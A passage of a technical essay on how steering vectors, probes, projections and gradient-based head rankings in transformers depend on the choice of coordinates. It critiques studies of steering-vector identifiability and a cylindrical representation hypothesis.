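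w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ w

the inverse transpose of A times w. Fitting the probe again produces these weights automatically if the fitting procedure looks only at the scores. Many procedures also penalise large weights, and that penalty depends on the coordinates unless A is a rotation or reflection.

This difference matters when people use probe weights as a steering vector, because the same method can steer one model and have no effect on an equivalent one. In the example above, the vector (0, 1) becomes (1, 1) in the rewritten model if it is a difference of means, but stays (0, 1) if it is a set of probe weights. Adding (0, 1) in the original model moves the output from 3 to 4. Adding (1, 1) in the rewritten model does the same, but adding the refitted probe weights (0, 1) leaves the output at 3, because the new readout gives the second coordinate zero weight.

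Multiplying a probe w by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations converts it into a vector that can safely be added. The rewriting changes Σ to AΣAᵀ, and multiplying this by w′ gives AΣw, so Σw transforms in the same way as a difference of means. Whether Σw is a good steering vector is a separate question, which depends on how one measures the side effects.

Another common edit removes a direction from the activation. The usual formula is orthogonal projection, which multiplies h by

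I − v vᵀ / (vᵀv)

where I is the identity matrix. Recomputing this with Av in place of v gives the right edit for every v only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with rescaling all coordinates by the same factor. The clamp shows how it fails otherwise. Removing v = (1, 0) from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1) and an output of 1. The shear leaves v as (1, 0), so removing it from (3, 1) gives (0, 1) again, and the output is 0.

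The general version uses a probe w as well as a direction v:

I − v wᵀ / (wᵀv)

The probe w measures how much of the concept is present, and v is the direction in which the activation moves to remove it. After the rewriting, v wᵀ becomes A v wᵀ A⁻¹ while wᵀv does not change, so the whole matrix becomes A times the original times A⁻¹, as required. In the example, v and w are both (1, 0) at first. The rewriting leaves v unchanged but turns w into (1, −1). The new probe measures 3 − 1 = 2 from (3, 1), and subtracting 2 times (1, 0) gives (1, 1) and the correct output of 1. A coordinate clamp hides the distinction between w and v because it uses the same coordinate for both the measurement and the direction of movement. The general formula requires the editor to choose w, and different choices remove different things.

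Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, has the same weakness as orthogonal projection. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. The shear turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of about 0.71. Someone who judged two concepts unrelated because their directions were perpendicular would reach a different conclusion in an equivalent model.

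How much this matters depends on where in the transformer the vectors come from, because each place allows different changes of coordinates.

| Place | Exact changes of coordinates | Cosine similarity and orthogonal projection | Clamping one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotations and reflections | Safe | Depends on coordinates |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible matrix | Depend on coordinates | Depends on coordinates |
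| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and a rescaling for each pair | Depend on coordinates | Depends on coordinates |
| GELU neurons | Reordering | Safe | Safe if the neuron's number moves too |
| SwiGLU neurons | Reordering and separate rescaling | Depend on coordinates | Safe for clamping to zero |

The table applies to the residual stream itself, where most researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, so they have little to worry about. Some people instead record the normalised copy that a layer reads. The gains rescale each coordinate of that copy separately, so moving them into the next weight matrix changes the cosine similarities measured there.

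In models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, a layer can also add any multiple of the all-ones vector to the residual stream without affecting the output, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries. This can change cosines too, but subtracting each vector's mean entry before comparing them removes the problem.

### Inference-Time Intervention

The problem is more serious inside attention heads, where one of the best-known steering methods works. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, answer questions more truthfully. They turned TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to elicit answers based on common misconceptions, into 5,918 pairs, each containing a question and either a correct or an incorrect answer.

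For every attention head, they recorded the head's output at the last token of each pair and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They then chose the most accurate heads, typically 48, and at every step of generation added

α σ θ

to each chosen head's output. Here θ is that head's "truthful" direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is one strength for all heads. The addition comes after the head has gathered information from other tokens and before the output matrix W_O, which is exactly where a head allows any invertible change of coordinates.

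Without the edit, LLaMA-7B gave answers that were both truthful and informative 30.5% of the time. The edit raised this to 42.3% when θ was the difference between the means of true and false answers, and to 34.8% when θ came from the probe weights. A random direction gave 31.2%. But the difference of means also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text much more than the probe weights did (a KL divergence of 0.27 against 0.06, where 0 means no change). On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the same score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

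The following analysis uses the rules above to determine how much of this method stays the same when the coordinates inside a head change. It is not taken from Li and colleagues' paper.

A change of coordinates doesn't affect which heads are chosen, because a probe's accuracy depends only on its scores, apart from the effect of any penalty on its weights. The direction also stays equivalent if it is a difference of means, because it transforms with the activations. The strength of the edit can change, because the formula multiplies a θ of length 1 by a standard deviation σ, and both length and standard deviation depend on the coordinates. Rotations preserve both. Doubling every coordinate also leaves the edit's effect unchanged, because θ still has length 1 and σ doubles, so the edit doubles along with the activations.

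Shears do change the effect. Suppose a head's output has two coordinates with unit covariance, meaning that each has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, and the truthful direction is (0, 1). Then σ is 1, and at α = 1 the edit adds (0, 1). After the shear used above, the direction is (1, 1), or (1, 1)/√2 at length 1. The covariance matrix becomes AAᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], so the variance along the direction is

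(2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 2.5

and σ is about 1.58. The edit therefore adds 1.58 · (1, 1)/√2, or about 1.12 · (1, 1). In the original coordinates this is 1.12 · (0, 1), so the edit is about 12% stronger even though the two models are equivalent and the recipe is the same.

Unequal rescaling can change the edit's strength. Suppose the truthful direction is proportional to (3, 1), again with unit covariance, and someone triples the second coordinate while dividing the matching column of W_O by three. The same calculation gives an edit two thirds stronger. This factor depends on the head, so adjusting the shared strength α can't fully correct for it across 48 heads.

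The simplest solution is to add a multiple of the raw difference of means, δ, without rescaling it. If the heads need a common scale, dividing δ by √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) works in all coordinates, because this quantity doesn't change when δ becomes Aδ and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ.

When an edit uses probe weights, moving to an equivalent model can change its direction as well as its strength, which complicates the comparison between 42.3% and 34.8%. A classical linear discriminant, a standard kind of probe, has weights Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance within each class and δ is the difference between the class means. In coordinates where Σ is the identity, these weights point along δ. If the trained probes behave similarly, the two methods would use nearly the same directions in some equivalent models, so the gap between their results is partly due to LLaMA's particular coordinates.

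Li and colleagues also tested a version that ignores the division into heads. It pools the coordinates of all the heads' outputs and edits those with the largest probe coefficients. At its best strength, this version scored 39.2%, compared with 42.3% for choosing whole heads. It also did far more damage to ordinary text prediction, raising the loss from the unedited model's 2.16 to 4.01, compared with 2.41 for choosing whole heads. The individual coordinates of a head's output are arbitrary, so the same method would generally select different ones in an equivalent model. That may help explain the poor result, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

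A finished edit is easier to transfer between equivalent models than the recipe for making it. Li and colleagues point out that their method always adds the same vector to the residual stream at a given layer, so one can store the edit as a bias, the sum of α W_O σ θ over the chosen heads. Changes of coordinates inside a head cancel in this product, so someone who publishes the bias only has to account for rotations of the residual stream.

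### Gradients under rewriting

*Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that some compression tools rewrite models in this way, by equalising the ranges of weights in neighbouring layers, shifting scale from activations into weights, or rotating the stream before deleting parts of it. The paper tests how such rewritings affect gradients, which people use to decide which parts of a model matter. It studies gradients with respect to weights and does not edit activations, but the underlying problem is the same.

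A gradient measures how much the loss changes per unit of a weight, so it depends on the unit. If a rewriting doubles a weight and halves its partner, the first weight's gradient halves and the partner's doubles. The paper proves that rescaling each head separately can put the heads in any order of gradient size without changing the model's function, as long as the gradients involved are not zero.

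To see whether this affects real decisions, the paper audits text classifiers (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA), an image classifier, GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and TinyLlama. It also tests six low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a model. The main rewriting multiplies each head's query weights by a factor c and divides its key weights by c, or does the same with its value and output weights. The factors differ between heads and range from 0.125 to 10 in the main tests. Each audit follows the paper's checklist and compares how the two versions rank the heads by gradient size.

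Across 66 audits of single layers in the text classifiers, no prediction changed and the logits agreed to within 0.00002. Yet in the median audit, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was the same before and after. The rankings then led to different results when the paper used them to remove heads:

| Model and test | Heads removed | Chosen in original coordinates | Chosen in rewritten coordinates |
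|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, film-review sentiment | 22 of 144 with the smallest gradients | 50.92% accuracy | 94.84% accuracy |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 22 of 144 with the largest gradients | 15.75% accuracy | 89.62% accuracy |
| GPT-2-medium, Wikipedia text | 3 with the smallest gradients in one layer | perplexity 46.92 | perplexity 50.09 |

The ELECTRA result is striking because the two lists share 18 of their 22 heads. The list from the original coordinates contains every head in the last layer, and removing them reduces the model to guessing. The other list omits two of those heads. The result also shows that a model's released coordinates are not necessarily the best for this purpose. With the image classifier, where the aim was to find the most important heads, the original coordinates did much better.

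The factors behind these three results are far from what training produces. In the eight public models the paper measures, factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would balance the paired weights in every head. Even its "mild" rewritings use factors from 0.5 to 2, which create more imbalance than any of those models contains. Mild rewritings left an average of 79% of DistilBERT's top three heads unchanged, but they changed the accuracy of a pruned RoBERTa by 17.9 percentage points on a paraphrase task and by less than one point on sentiment. In GPT-2, mild rewritings had a larger effect than the one in the table when heads were chosen from all layers at once. Removing the 15% of heads with the largest gradients gave perplexities that differed by 8.7 between the two versions of GPT-2-medium and by 18.3 between those of GPT-2-large. The experiments show that models computing the same function can have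 different gradient rankings, but not that rankings in released models are usually misleading.

Measuring each head's effect by removing it and observing the output selected the same heads in all 66 audits, as the algebra predicts, because zeroing a head's output has the same effect in every coordinate system. Balancing the sizes of the paired weights before computing gradients also gave the same selection every time. But the paper warns that the selections from two balanced models can match and still remove heads that the model needs.

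The same caution applies to steering with gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation transforms like a set of probe weights, so adding it to the activation has the same effect after a rotation of the residual stream, but its effect can change after a general change of coordinates inside a head.

### Preferred coordinates

Researchers who work with trained models reasonably object that, although the algebra treats all equivalent sets of weights alike, training produces one particular set, whose coordinates may be special. The coordinates of MLP neurons are special by construction, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so most ways of mixing neurons would change what the model computes. The architecture of a model like Llama permits any rotation of the residual stream, so anything special about the stream's coordinates has to come from training.

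There is good evidence that some coordinates are special. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes outlier dimensions, coordinates of the residual stream with unusually large values. *BERT Busters* (2021) finds that disabling a few of them, less than 0.0001% of the parameters, severely disrupts BERT and related models. GPT-2 also has outlier dimensions, though the effect of disabling them varies between models.

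However, BERT is not the best guide to newer models, because it normalises the stream itself, whereas GPT-2 and Llama normalise a copy for each layer's input. BERT's gains therefore stay in the stream and cannot all be moved into the next matrices. If the gains differ from one another, the stream's coordinates can only be reordered or have their signs flipped. *BERT Busters* attributes the outliers to large gains and biases that fall in the same dimension throughout the model, so BERT's architecture may account for part of the effect.

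For models without this restriction, a leading explanation is Adam, the optimiser that, with its variants, trains most language models. Adam uses running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient to set a separate step size for each weight, so its steps depend on the coordinates. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1), but Adam's first step is the same size in both coordinates, so it moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along the first axis, Adam moves along that axis, which is the original (3, 1) direction. Training from equivalent starting points can therefore lead to different functions as well as different coordinates.

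*Same Function, Different Gradients* measures this dependence in one layer of RoBERTa after rescaling the value and output weight matrices. Even with Adam's running averages converted correctly, a single step changed the product of the two matrices about 3.5 times as much as it did before rescaling, and in a different direction (the cosine between the two changes was 0.68).

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tests the link to outliers most directly. It introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing the running averages, so that Adam's special axes no longer coincide with the model's own. Models trained this way had almost no outlier activations. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution, measures how much a few extreme values dominate. *S2D* (2026) summarises related work in which it was above 100 in models trained with Adam and much lower in models trained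 with plain gradient descent. In a 2024 LessWrong post cited in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus also argued that Adam gives the residual stream a privileged basis.

So some coordinate systems are more natural than others for a trained model. If coordinate 138 has values a hundred times larger than those of its neighbours, that is a real feature of the released weights, and someone who edits the model without accounting for it may cause a lot of damage.

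Even so, the effect of clamping a coordinate still depends on the basis. Rotating the residual stream of a Llama-type model leaves every output unchanged, whatever weights training produced, but clamping coordinate 138 after the rotation is a different edit from clamping it before. The objection is still useful as a rule for gauge fixing. Instead of "coordinate 138", an editor can define the target as "the direction in which the activations have the highest kurtosis", which anyone can find again after a rotation.

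A large coordinate does not necessarily represent a concept. The *Primer* reports that the size of outlier dimensions correlates strongly with how often a token appears in the training data, a statistical property unlike concepts such as honesty or refusal. *S2D* describes the extreme sizes as mostly a by-product of optimisation, citing work in which rotating the basis removed the outliers without hurting performance. The exact symmetry guarantees that a rotation after training won't hurt performance, so OrthoAdam, which changes the training itself, is better evidence for the by-product claim.

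A few special axes also don't fix the orientation of most of the space. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found random-looking rotations between its nine copies of Pythia-70m. This is compatible with the work on outliers if each copy has a few outlier axes in different places, because a handful of axes would barely affect a comparison of whole spaces.

Researchers know much less about preferred coordinates inside attention heads, where the choice matters most for methods like Inference-Time Intervention. The near-equal sizes of paired weights in public models suggest that training fixes the overall scale of each head. For a head of size 128, that removes one of the 16,384 degrees of freedom between values and outputs.

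## Experiments on steering vectors that produce the same behaviour

The comparisons so far involved pairs of models with different weights and identical outputs. Ordinary steering leaves the weights alone. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that, even within one model, two vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect. In their view, every steering vector belongs to an infinite family of vectors that nobody can tell apart by looking at the model's outputs. If so, someone who finds a vector that makes a model more polite cannot infer that it is the direction in which the model represents politeness.

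*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims nearly the opposite, that the parts of a steering vector that point away from the main direction determine whether it works on a given input.

### The null-space argument

To first order, steering with a vector v at strength α shifts the logits by αJv, where J is the Jacobian. Adding any multiple of a nonzero vector v₀ from the null space of J to v leaves this shift unchanged, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. Venkatesh and Kurapath call this a gauge freedom, although no weights change. According to their proposition, the steering vector cannot be identified from outputs, to first order, whenever the null space has at least one dimension.

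Suppose an activation has three coordinates, the model has two logits, and J = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]]. At strength 1, the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) both shift the logits by (2, 1), because the third column of J is zero. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.41, so a researcher who compared their directions would not guess that they shift the logits equally.

Now let J = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0.01]], so that the third coordinate has a gain of 0.01. The vector (2, 1, 5) shifts the logits by (2, 1.05), which is hard to distinguish from (2, 1), but (2, 1, 100) shifts them by (2, 2). Vectors that differ along a low-gain direction are therefore only approximately equivalent, and only while the difference is small.

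The distinction matters because a real model may have low-gain directions but no exact null ones. A matrix with more columns than rows always has a null direction, and even the second J has one, (0, −0.01, 1). A language model's Jacobian has more rows than columns. For Llama-3.1-8B it has 128,256 rows, one per logit, and 4,096 columns, so its shape does not force any direction to be null. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely instead on the effective rank, which counts only directions whose gain exceeds a small fraction of the largest gain, such as a ten-thousandth. They expect the effective rank to be far below 4,096, but the related studies they cite examined weights rather than activations.

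The first-order approximation may also be poor at the strengths people use for steering, which they choose to be large enough to change behaviour visibly. For example, if the output is h₁ + h₂² and h₂ starts at 0, changing h₂ has no first-order effect. Adding 0.1 to h₂ changes the output by 0.01, but adding 3 changes it by 9.

### Null directions for one prompt and for all prompts

Because J varies with the prompt, v + v₀ can replace v on every prompt only if v₀ is in the null space of J for every prompt. This is a much stronger requirement than being in the null space for one prompt. For example, if activations have two coordinates and the output depends only on the first for one prompt and only on the second for another, each prompt has a null direction, but no direction is null for both.

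Transformer symmetries give an example of each kind. In GPT-2, the all-ones vector is null for every prompt and at any strength. After the last layer of a Llama-type model, the residual stream's own direction is almost exactly null, because normalisation cancels changes in the stream's length. This null direction varies by prompt because the stream does.

Venkatesh and Kurapath discuss this problem in an appendix. They stack the Jacobians of many prompts and correctly show that the part of v that lies in every prompt's null space can't be determined from any amount of output data. But they illustrate this by supposing that every prompt to Qwen2.5-3B is sensitive to the same 139 of 2,048 dimensions, which assumes the overlap they need to show. If the sensitive directions of different prompts were unrelated, 15 prompts would cover the whole space. With their figures for Llama-3.1-8B, 57 of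 4,096 dimensions, it would take 72. The sensitive directions of real prompts surely overlap to some degree, but nobody has measured how much in these experiments.

### What the experiments found

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed the steering vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They then generated text from 100 other prompts, both with v and with v plus a random unit vector orthogonal to v, and scored the texts for the trait.

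They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, and they treated anything lower as negligible. The average d across traits was 0.119 for one model and 0.131 for the other. When they repeated the test with 50 random directions per trait, d for sentiment was above 0.2.

They also compared v with a vector from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The two vectors pointed in very different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by a d of less than 0.27.

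These results fit the null-space account, but they would also appear if steering had no effect on the scores. Several features of the experiments make that possibility hard to rule out.

### Whether the steering vector did anything

None of the paper's tables compares the trait scores under v with those under no steering. This matters because steering often fails. *Steering off Course* (2025) found no improvement in many models, and steering sometimes made performance worse. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found a positive effect on average for all seven types of prompt tested, but the effect varied greatly between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended.

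More worryingly, in an earlier version of their paper, which covered three traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with the random orthogonal vector alone, without v, and found it 95.6% to 101.5% as effective as v. The abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the ICLR 2026 version, presents this range, rounded to 95–100%, as evidence that steering vectors are not identifiable.

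The 95% efficacy of steering with the orthogonal vector u alone is evidence against the null-space explanation. If u is in the null space, then Ju = 0, and steering with u alone should do nothing. If u alone has the same effect as v, then Ju = Jv to first order. If v + u also has the same effect as v, then Jv + Ju = Jv, so Ju = 0. Both findings can hold to first order only if Jv = 0, which means that v has no effect either.

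A simpler explanation is that the scores could not detect a change. In the earlier version, the authors scored texts from 0 to 1 by counting words and stylistic features associated with each trait. They attribute some of their odd values to a ceiling in these scores. They also report that formality scores in Qwen differed by less than 0.022, or less than 2.5%, between v and v + u, which implies scores of nearly 0.9. If almost every text scores about 0.9, almost any two vectors will appear to have the same effect.

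The comparison with PCA has the same weakness, because the scores would also be equal if neither vector affected the trait. The PCA vector has a cosine of −0.54 with v, so it points partly against v, and one would expect it to reduce the trait if v increases it. The null-space account can explain equal scores, because the two vectors may differ only in null directions. For example, (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) have a cosine of −0.6 but the same effect under the first J above.

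### The size of the perturbation

How much adding an orthogonal unit vector changes the direction of v depends on the length of v. If v has length 1, the sum is at 45 degrees to v. If v has length 10, the cosine between v and the sum is 0.995, and no theory of steering would predict a noticeable difference in behaviour. The paper does not give the length of v, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

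The effect of a steering vector also depends on the size of the activation, because normalisation divides by it. A stream of 4,096 entries with a typical size of 1 has length 64, so adding a unit vector changes it by less than 2%. If the typical entry is 0.1, the same vector changes it by about 16%.

The earlier version scaled the orthogonal part so that the perturbed vector had about the same length as v. But adding an orthogonal vector to v always increases its length, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the two lengths can be close only if the added part is small compared with v or the sum is rescaled afterwards.

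One test did use a perturbation as long as v, and measured its effect on the logits directly. The orthogonal vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v did, so it was far from a null direction. The paper instead emphasises a ratio, R, which is the change from adding the orthogonal vector to v divided by the change from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. R was below 1 for every model and trait, which the paper takes as a sign that orthogonal perturbations preserve the output unusually well.

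However, R would be below 1 even if orthogonal vectors had no special property. Let v move the logits by a distance a, and let any other vector of that length move them by b. Adding an orthogonal vector changes the logits by b. Replacing v removes its effect and adds an unrelated one, and because unrelated shifts in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, the total change is about √(a² + b²). So R is about

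b / √(a² + b²)

which is always less than 1. If the orthogonal vector moves the logits exactly as far as v, R is 0.71.

### Small differences and equivalence

Even if two groups of 100 scores come from the same distribution, chance alone gives d an average size of about 0.11. The reported averages of 0.119 and 0.131 are barely higher, so the main experiment detected almost no difference, as the authors predicted.

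But failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence. The standard test is to choose a margin in advance, here 0.2, and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With 100 scores per group, the 90% interval used for this test extends about 0.23 either side of the measured d, so a single comparison could not show equivalence even if the measured difference were zero. About 540 scores per group would give a 90% chance of showing it for two vectors that really are equivalent. Pooling results over many random directions, or comparing outputs prompt by prompt, could provide the missing precision, but only if the analysis keeps the sign of each difference, because noise does not cancel out in an average of absolute values.

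The results are also inconsistent across the paper's own tests. The earlier version repeated the comparison on four kinds of prompts, such as medical or legal topics and emails or tweets, and d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 in 24 conditions, always above the 0.2 threshold. In the five-trait version, a test across several kinds of prompts gave a d of about 0.7 on prompts like those used to extract the vectors, while the main table gives 0.05 to 0.19.

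### Activation covariance and the Jacobian

To estimate the size of the null space of J, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and computed the rank of the covariance matrix, which is the number of directions in which the activations varied. The rank was 57 for Llama and 139 for Qwen. They conclude that the null space fills 86% to 94% of the activation space.

Covariance describes how activations vary across prompts, while the Jacobian describes how the output changes with the activations. The two can have different null spaces. Suppose the activations on three prompts are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the output is the sum of the coordinates. The covariance has the null direction (0, 1), because the second coordinate never varies. But adding (0, 1) raises the output by 1, as much as adding (1, 0) does. The Jacobian's null direction is (1, −1). The paper acknowledges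 that it does not compare the two null spaces.

The count also depends on the number of prompts. Activations from 200 prompts cannot vary in more than 200 directions, so at least 90% of Qwen's 2,048 dimensions would appear null whatever the model computes. The percentages also seem to be wrong. They equal 1 − 57/1,000 and 1 − 139/1,000, but dividing by the actual widths gives 98.6% and 93.2%.

None of this refutes the proposition. If a first-order null space exists, steering vectors are non-identifiable, and methods that steer within estimated null spaces depend on something similar. The experiments don't establish how large the shared null space is or whether their perturbations were in it. A direction orthogonal to v need not be null. With the first J above, for example, (0, 1, 0) is orthogonal to (1, 0, 0) and has an equally large effect.

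### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao and colleagues begin with a problem for the common assumption that a model represents each concept as a direction, with unrelated concepts perpendicular to each other. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some must overlap, and no change of coordinates can make them all perpendicular. Steering towards one concept will then also affect others.

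For a given input, let r be the model's representation and r_c the representation of a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The difference v_d = r_c − r is the central axis for that input. Under the hypothesis, v_d is a sum of contributions from many concepts. Suppose the target concept contributes (2, 1) and all the others together contribute (1, −1). The second components cancel, so the sum is (3, 0) and the axis points along the first coordinate.

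A steering vector computed in practice is an average over many training examples and will not match v_d exactly. If it is (3, 0.5), its off-axis part points the same way as the target concept's, and Gao and colleagues expect the concept to appear sooner. If it is (3, −0.5), the off-axis part favours the competing concepts, and the target concept may appear late or not at all. Both vectors make the same angle with the axis, so that angle alone is not enough to predict the result.

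In the full theory, the off-axis space has many dimensions, but here it is summarised by a plane. One direction in the plane comes from the target concept and the other from the main variation among the remaining concepts. The angle within this plane is the phase, and the range of phases that helps steering is the sensitive sector. The name comes from the cylinder that the axis and the plane around it suggest.

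They prove that v and v_d do not determine the sensitive sector. With more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same v_d but have different sectors. The proof does not rule out predicting the outcome by other means, such as computing the Jacobian for that input.

### Evidence for the cylinder

Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They steered the residual stream, where vectors that are orthogonal in one model are also orthogonal in every equivalent model. Another language model labelled each output as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. Its labels matched one human annotator's on 94% of 102 outputs.

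Their most direct test split v into a part along the input's own v_d and a remainder orthogonal to it. They multiplied the remainder by 1 − ρ and raised ρ from 0 to 1 in 25 steps, generating text at 25 steering strengths at each step. When more of the remainder was kept, both the concept and corrupted text appeared at lower strengths. Removing the remainder completely gave the most stable text.

This shows that the remainder affects the output, but part of the effect may come from the size of the edit. Removing the remainder, which is orthogonal to v_d, shortens the vector. If v is at 60 degrees to v_d, its length halves, so the same strength setting produces an edit half as large. The concept and the damage to the text should then both appear at higher strength settings. Replacing the remainder with a random orthogonal vector of the same length would have separated the effect of direction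 from that of size.

To map the cylinder, they optimised steering vectors for individual inputs at 20 lengths, from 0.1 to 2 times the length of v_d. PCA of these vectors gave an axis and a plane. They then added vectors with different phases in the plane and measured the loss, which is low when the model favours the target text over its original output. In one example, vectors from two opposite sectors produced the target concept at first, but as the push along the axis grew, only those in the sensitive sector still did. In another example, a large enough push produced the concept at every phase.

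Three components explained 95% of the variation in the optimised vectors, and the first alone explained 79%. This supports a cylinder less strongly than it seems to, because the procedure started every optimisation from a multiple of v_d and varied its length twentyfold, which almost guarantees a dominant first component.

A control with random directions is more informative:

| Measurement on Gemma-2B-IT | Optimised directions | Random directions |
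|---|---|---|
| Range of mean loss along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Range of mean loss across phases | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Phase has about seven times as much effect in the optimised plane as in a random one, but even there its effect is less than a tenth of the axis's. The control shows only that directions found by optimisation affect the loss more than random ones, which the null-space account also predicts.

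Gao and colleagues also found that inputs with similar difference vectors did not need similar steering strengths to make the concept appear. The correlation was −0.034 on Gemma and 0.019 on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This fits their claim that the axis does not reveal the sensitive sector, though noisy measurements of the required strength would also lower the correlation.

The paper also fits steerability, the gain in success rate per unit of vector length, to a formula proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between v and v_d and both exponents are positive. The best correlation had a single peak as the exponents varied, as predicted. But the formula gives zero steerability when v points exactly along v_d, since sin 0 = 0. Elsewhere the paper treats this as the ideal case, in which the push along the axis is enough by itself. The paper describes its hypothesis as a conceptual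 framework that researchers cannot verify directly, and the evidence supports it only in that loose sense.

### How both accounts can be partly right

The two papers apply "orthogonal" to different vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath add random vectors orthogonal to v. Gao and colleagues examine the component of v orthogonal to v_d, which differs from input to input. That component is not random, because it comes from an average over training examples of the concept.

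In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of only about 0.02 in any given plane, so a random perturbation would lie almost entirely outside a plane of the kind Gao and colleagues describe. The flat losses in their random control are therefore consistent with a few specific directions having a large effect while most random ones have little.

A steering vector's effect can also vary between inputs without a cylinder. A Jacobian that changes with the prompt is enough to produce the reversals that Braun and colleagues observed. Let v = (1, 0.5). If a logit's Jacobian is (1, 0.5) for one prompt and (1, −3) for another, adding v raises the logit by 1.25 for the first prompt and lowers it by 0.5 for the second.

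Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, give a hint that orthogonal perturbations can affect a model's behaviour later in a text. They found a direction in Llama-3.1-70B associated with repetitive output, then steered along it and along four matched orthogonal directions. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature, the change in repetition had a correlation of 0.842 with the activation's later movement along the repetition direction, but only 0.199 with its immediate movement.

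The experiment used only one prompt and ten random seeds, and the main text does not report the effect of the orthogonal directions separately. The strong correlation is also less informative because position along this direction already had a rank correlation of 0.933 with repetition in unsteered text, which makes it close to another measure of repetition. Still, the result points to a gap in the null-space argument, which uses a Jacobian that covers only the next token. A steered activation also influences later tokens through attention, so a vector with no effect on the next token could still change the rest of the text.

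### An experiment to separate them

The accounts differ on directions that have almost no first-order effect on the model's output for a given input. If the null-space account holds at the steering strengths used in practice, changing a steering vector's component in those directions should make no difference. If the hypothesis of Gao and colleagues covers effects that the Jacobian misses, some of those changes should affect whether the concept appears.

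A researcher could test this by computing J for each input. For Llama-3.1-8B, J at one token position has about 525 million entries, or 2.1 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, which is manageable. The researcher would then split the part of v orthogonal to that input's v_d into a high-gain part and a low-gain part, and replace one part at a time with a different vector of the same length from the same set of directions. Unlike the penalty experiment, this keeps the size of the edit constant.

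If replacing the high-gain part changes the outcome but replacing the low-gain part does not, the sensitive sectors describe the Jacobian, and both accounts are compatible. If replacing the low-gain part changes when the concept appears, the first-order account fails at the strengths people use. If neither replacement has an effect, the off-axis part is irrelevant and the earlier results probably came from the size of the edit.

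The experiment needs a trait score that can still rise from its unsteered level, and steering with v must raise it before comparisons with other vectors are very informative. The researcher should score whole texts, fix an equivalence margin in advance, and collect several hundred outputs per condition. To test the stronger claim that one family of equivalent vectors works for every prompt, the researcher would have to find the shared low-gain directions on one set of prompts and test the replacement vectors on another.

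## Experiments that constrain a steering edit to limit side effects

In a residual stream of width 4,096, the edits that raise a target score by a given amount form, to first order, a 4,095-dimensional set. These edits can differ in all their other effects on the model, so steering requires a rule for choosing one.

Using a stated rule to choose among edits with the same effect on the target resembles gauge fixing, though researchers have presented the rules below as optimisation, projection or geometry. The comparison is limited because such edits, unlike equivalent descriptions of a model, can have very different side effects.

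### The least-cost edit

Let d be the edit, meaning the vector added to the activation, and let w be the gradient of the target score with respect to the activation. The edit changes the score by about wᵀd. We can compare edits using the penalty dᵀMd, where we choose the symmetric matrix M to set how strongly to penalise movement in each direction. The problem is to minimise dᵀMd while keeping wᵀd equal to a chosen amount c.

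At the minimum, no small adjustment that leaves wᵀd alone can lower the cost. The gradient of the cost, 2Md, must therefore point along w, which means that d is a multiple of M⁻¹w. The condition wᵀd = c fixes the multiple:

d = c M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w)

Suppose M = diag(4, 1), so that a change in the first coordinate is penalized four times as heavily as an equal change in the second, and let w = (1, 1) and c = 1. Then M⁻¹w = (0.25, 1), and dividing by wᵀM⁻¹w = 1.25 gives d = (0.2, 0.8). The penalty for this edit is 4 · 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8. An even split, d = (0.5, 0.5), changes the target by the same amount but has a penalty of 1.25.

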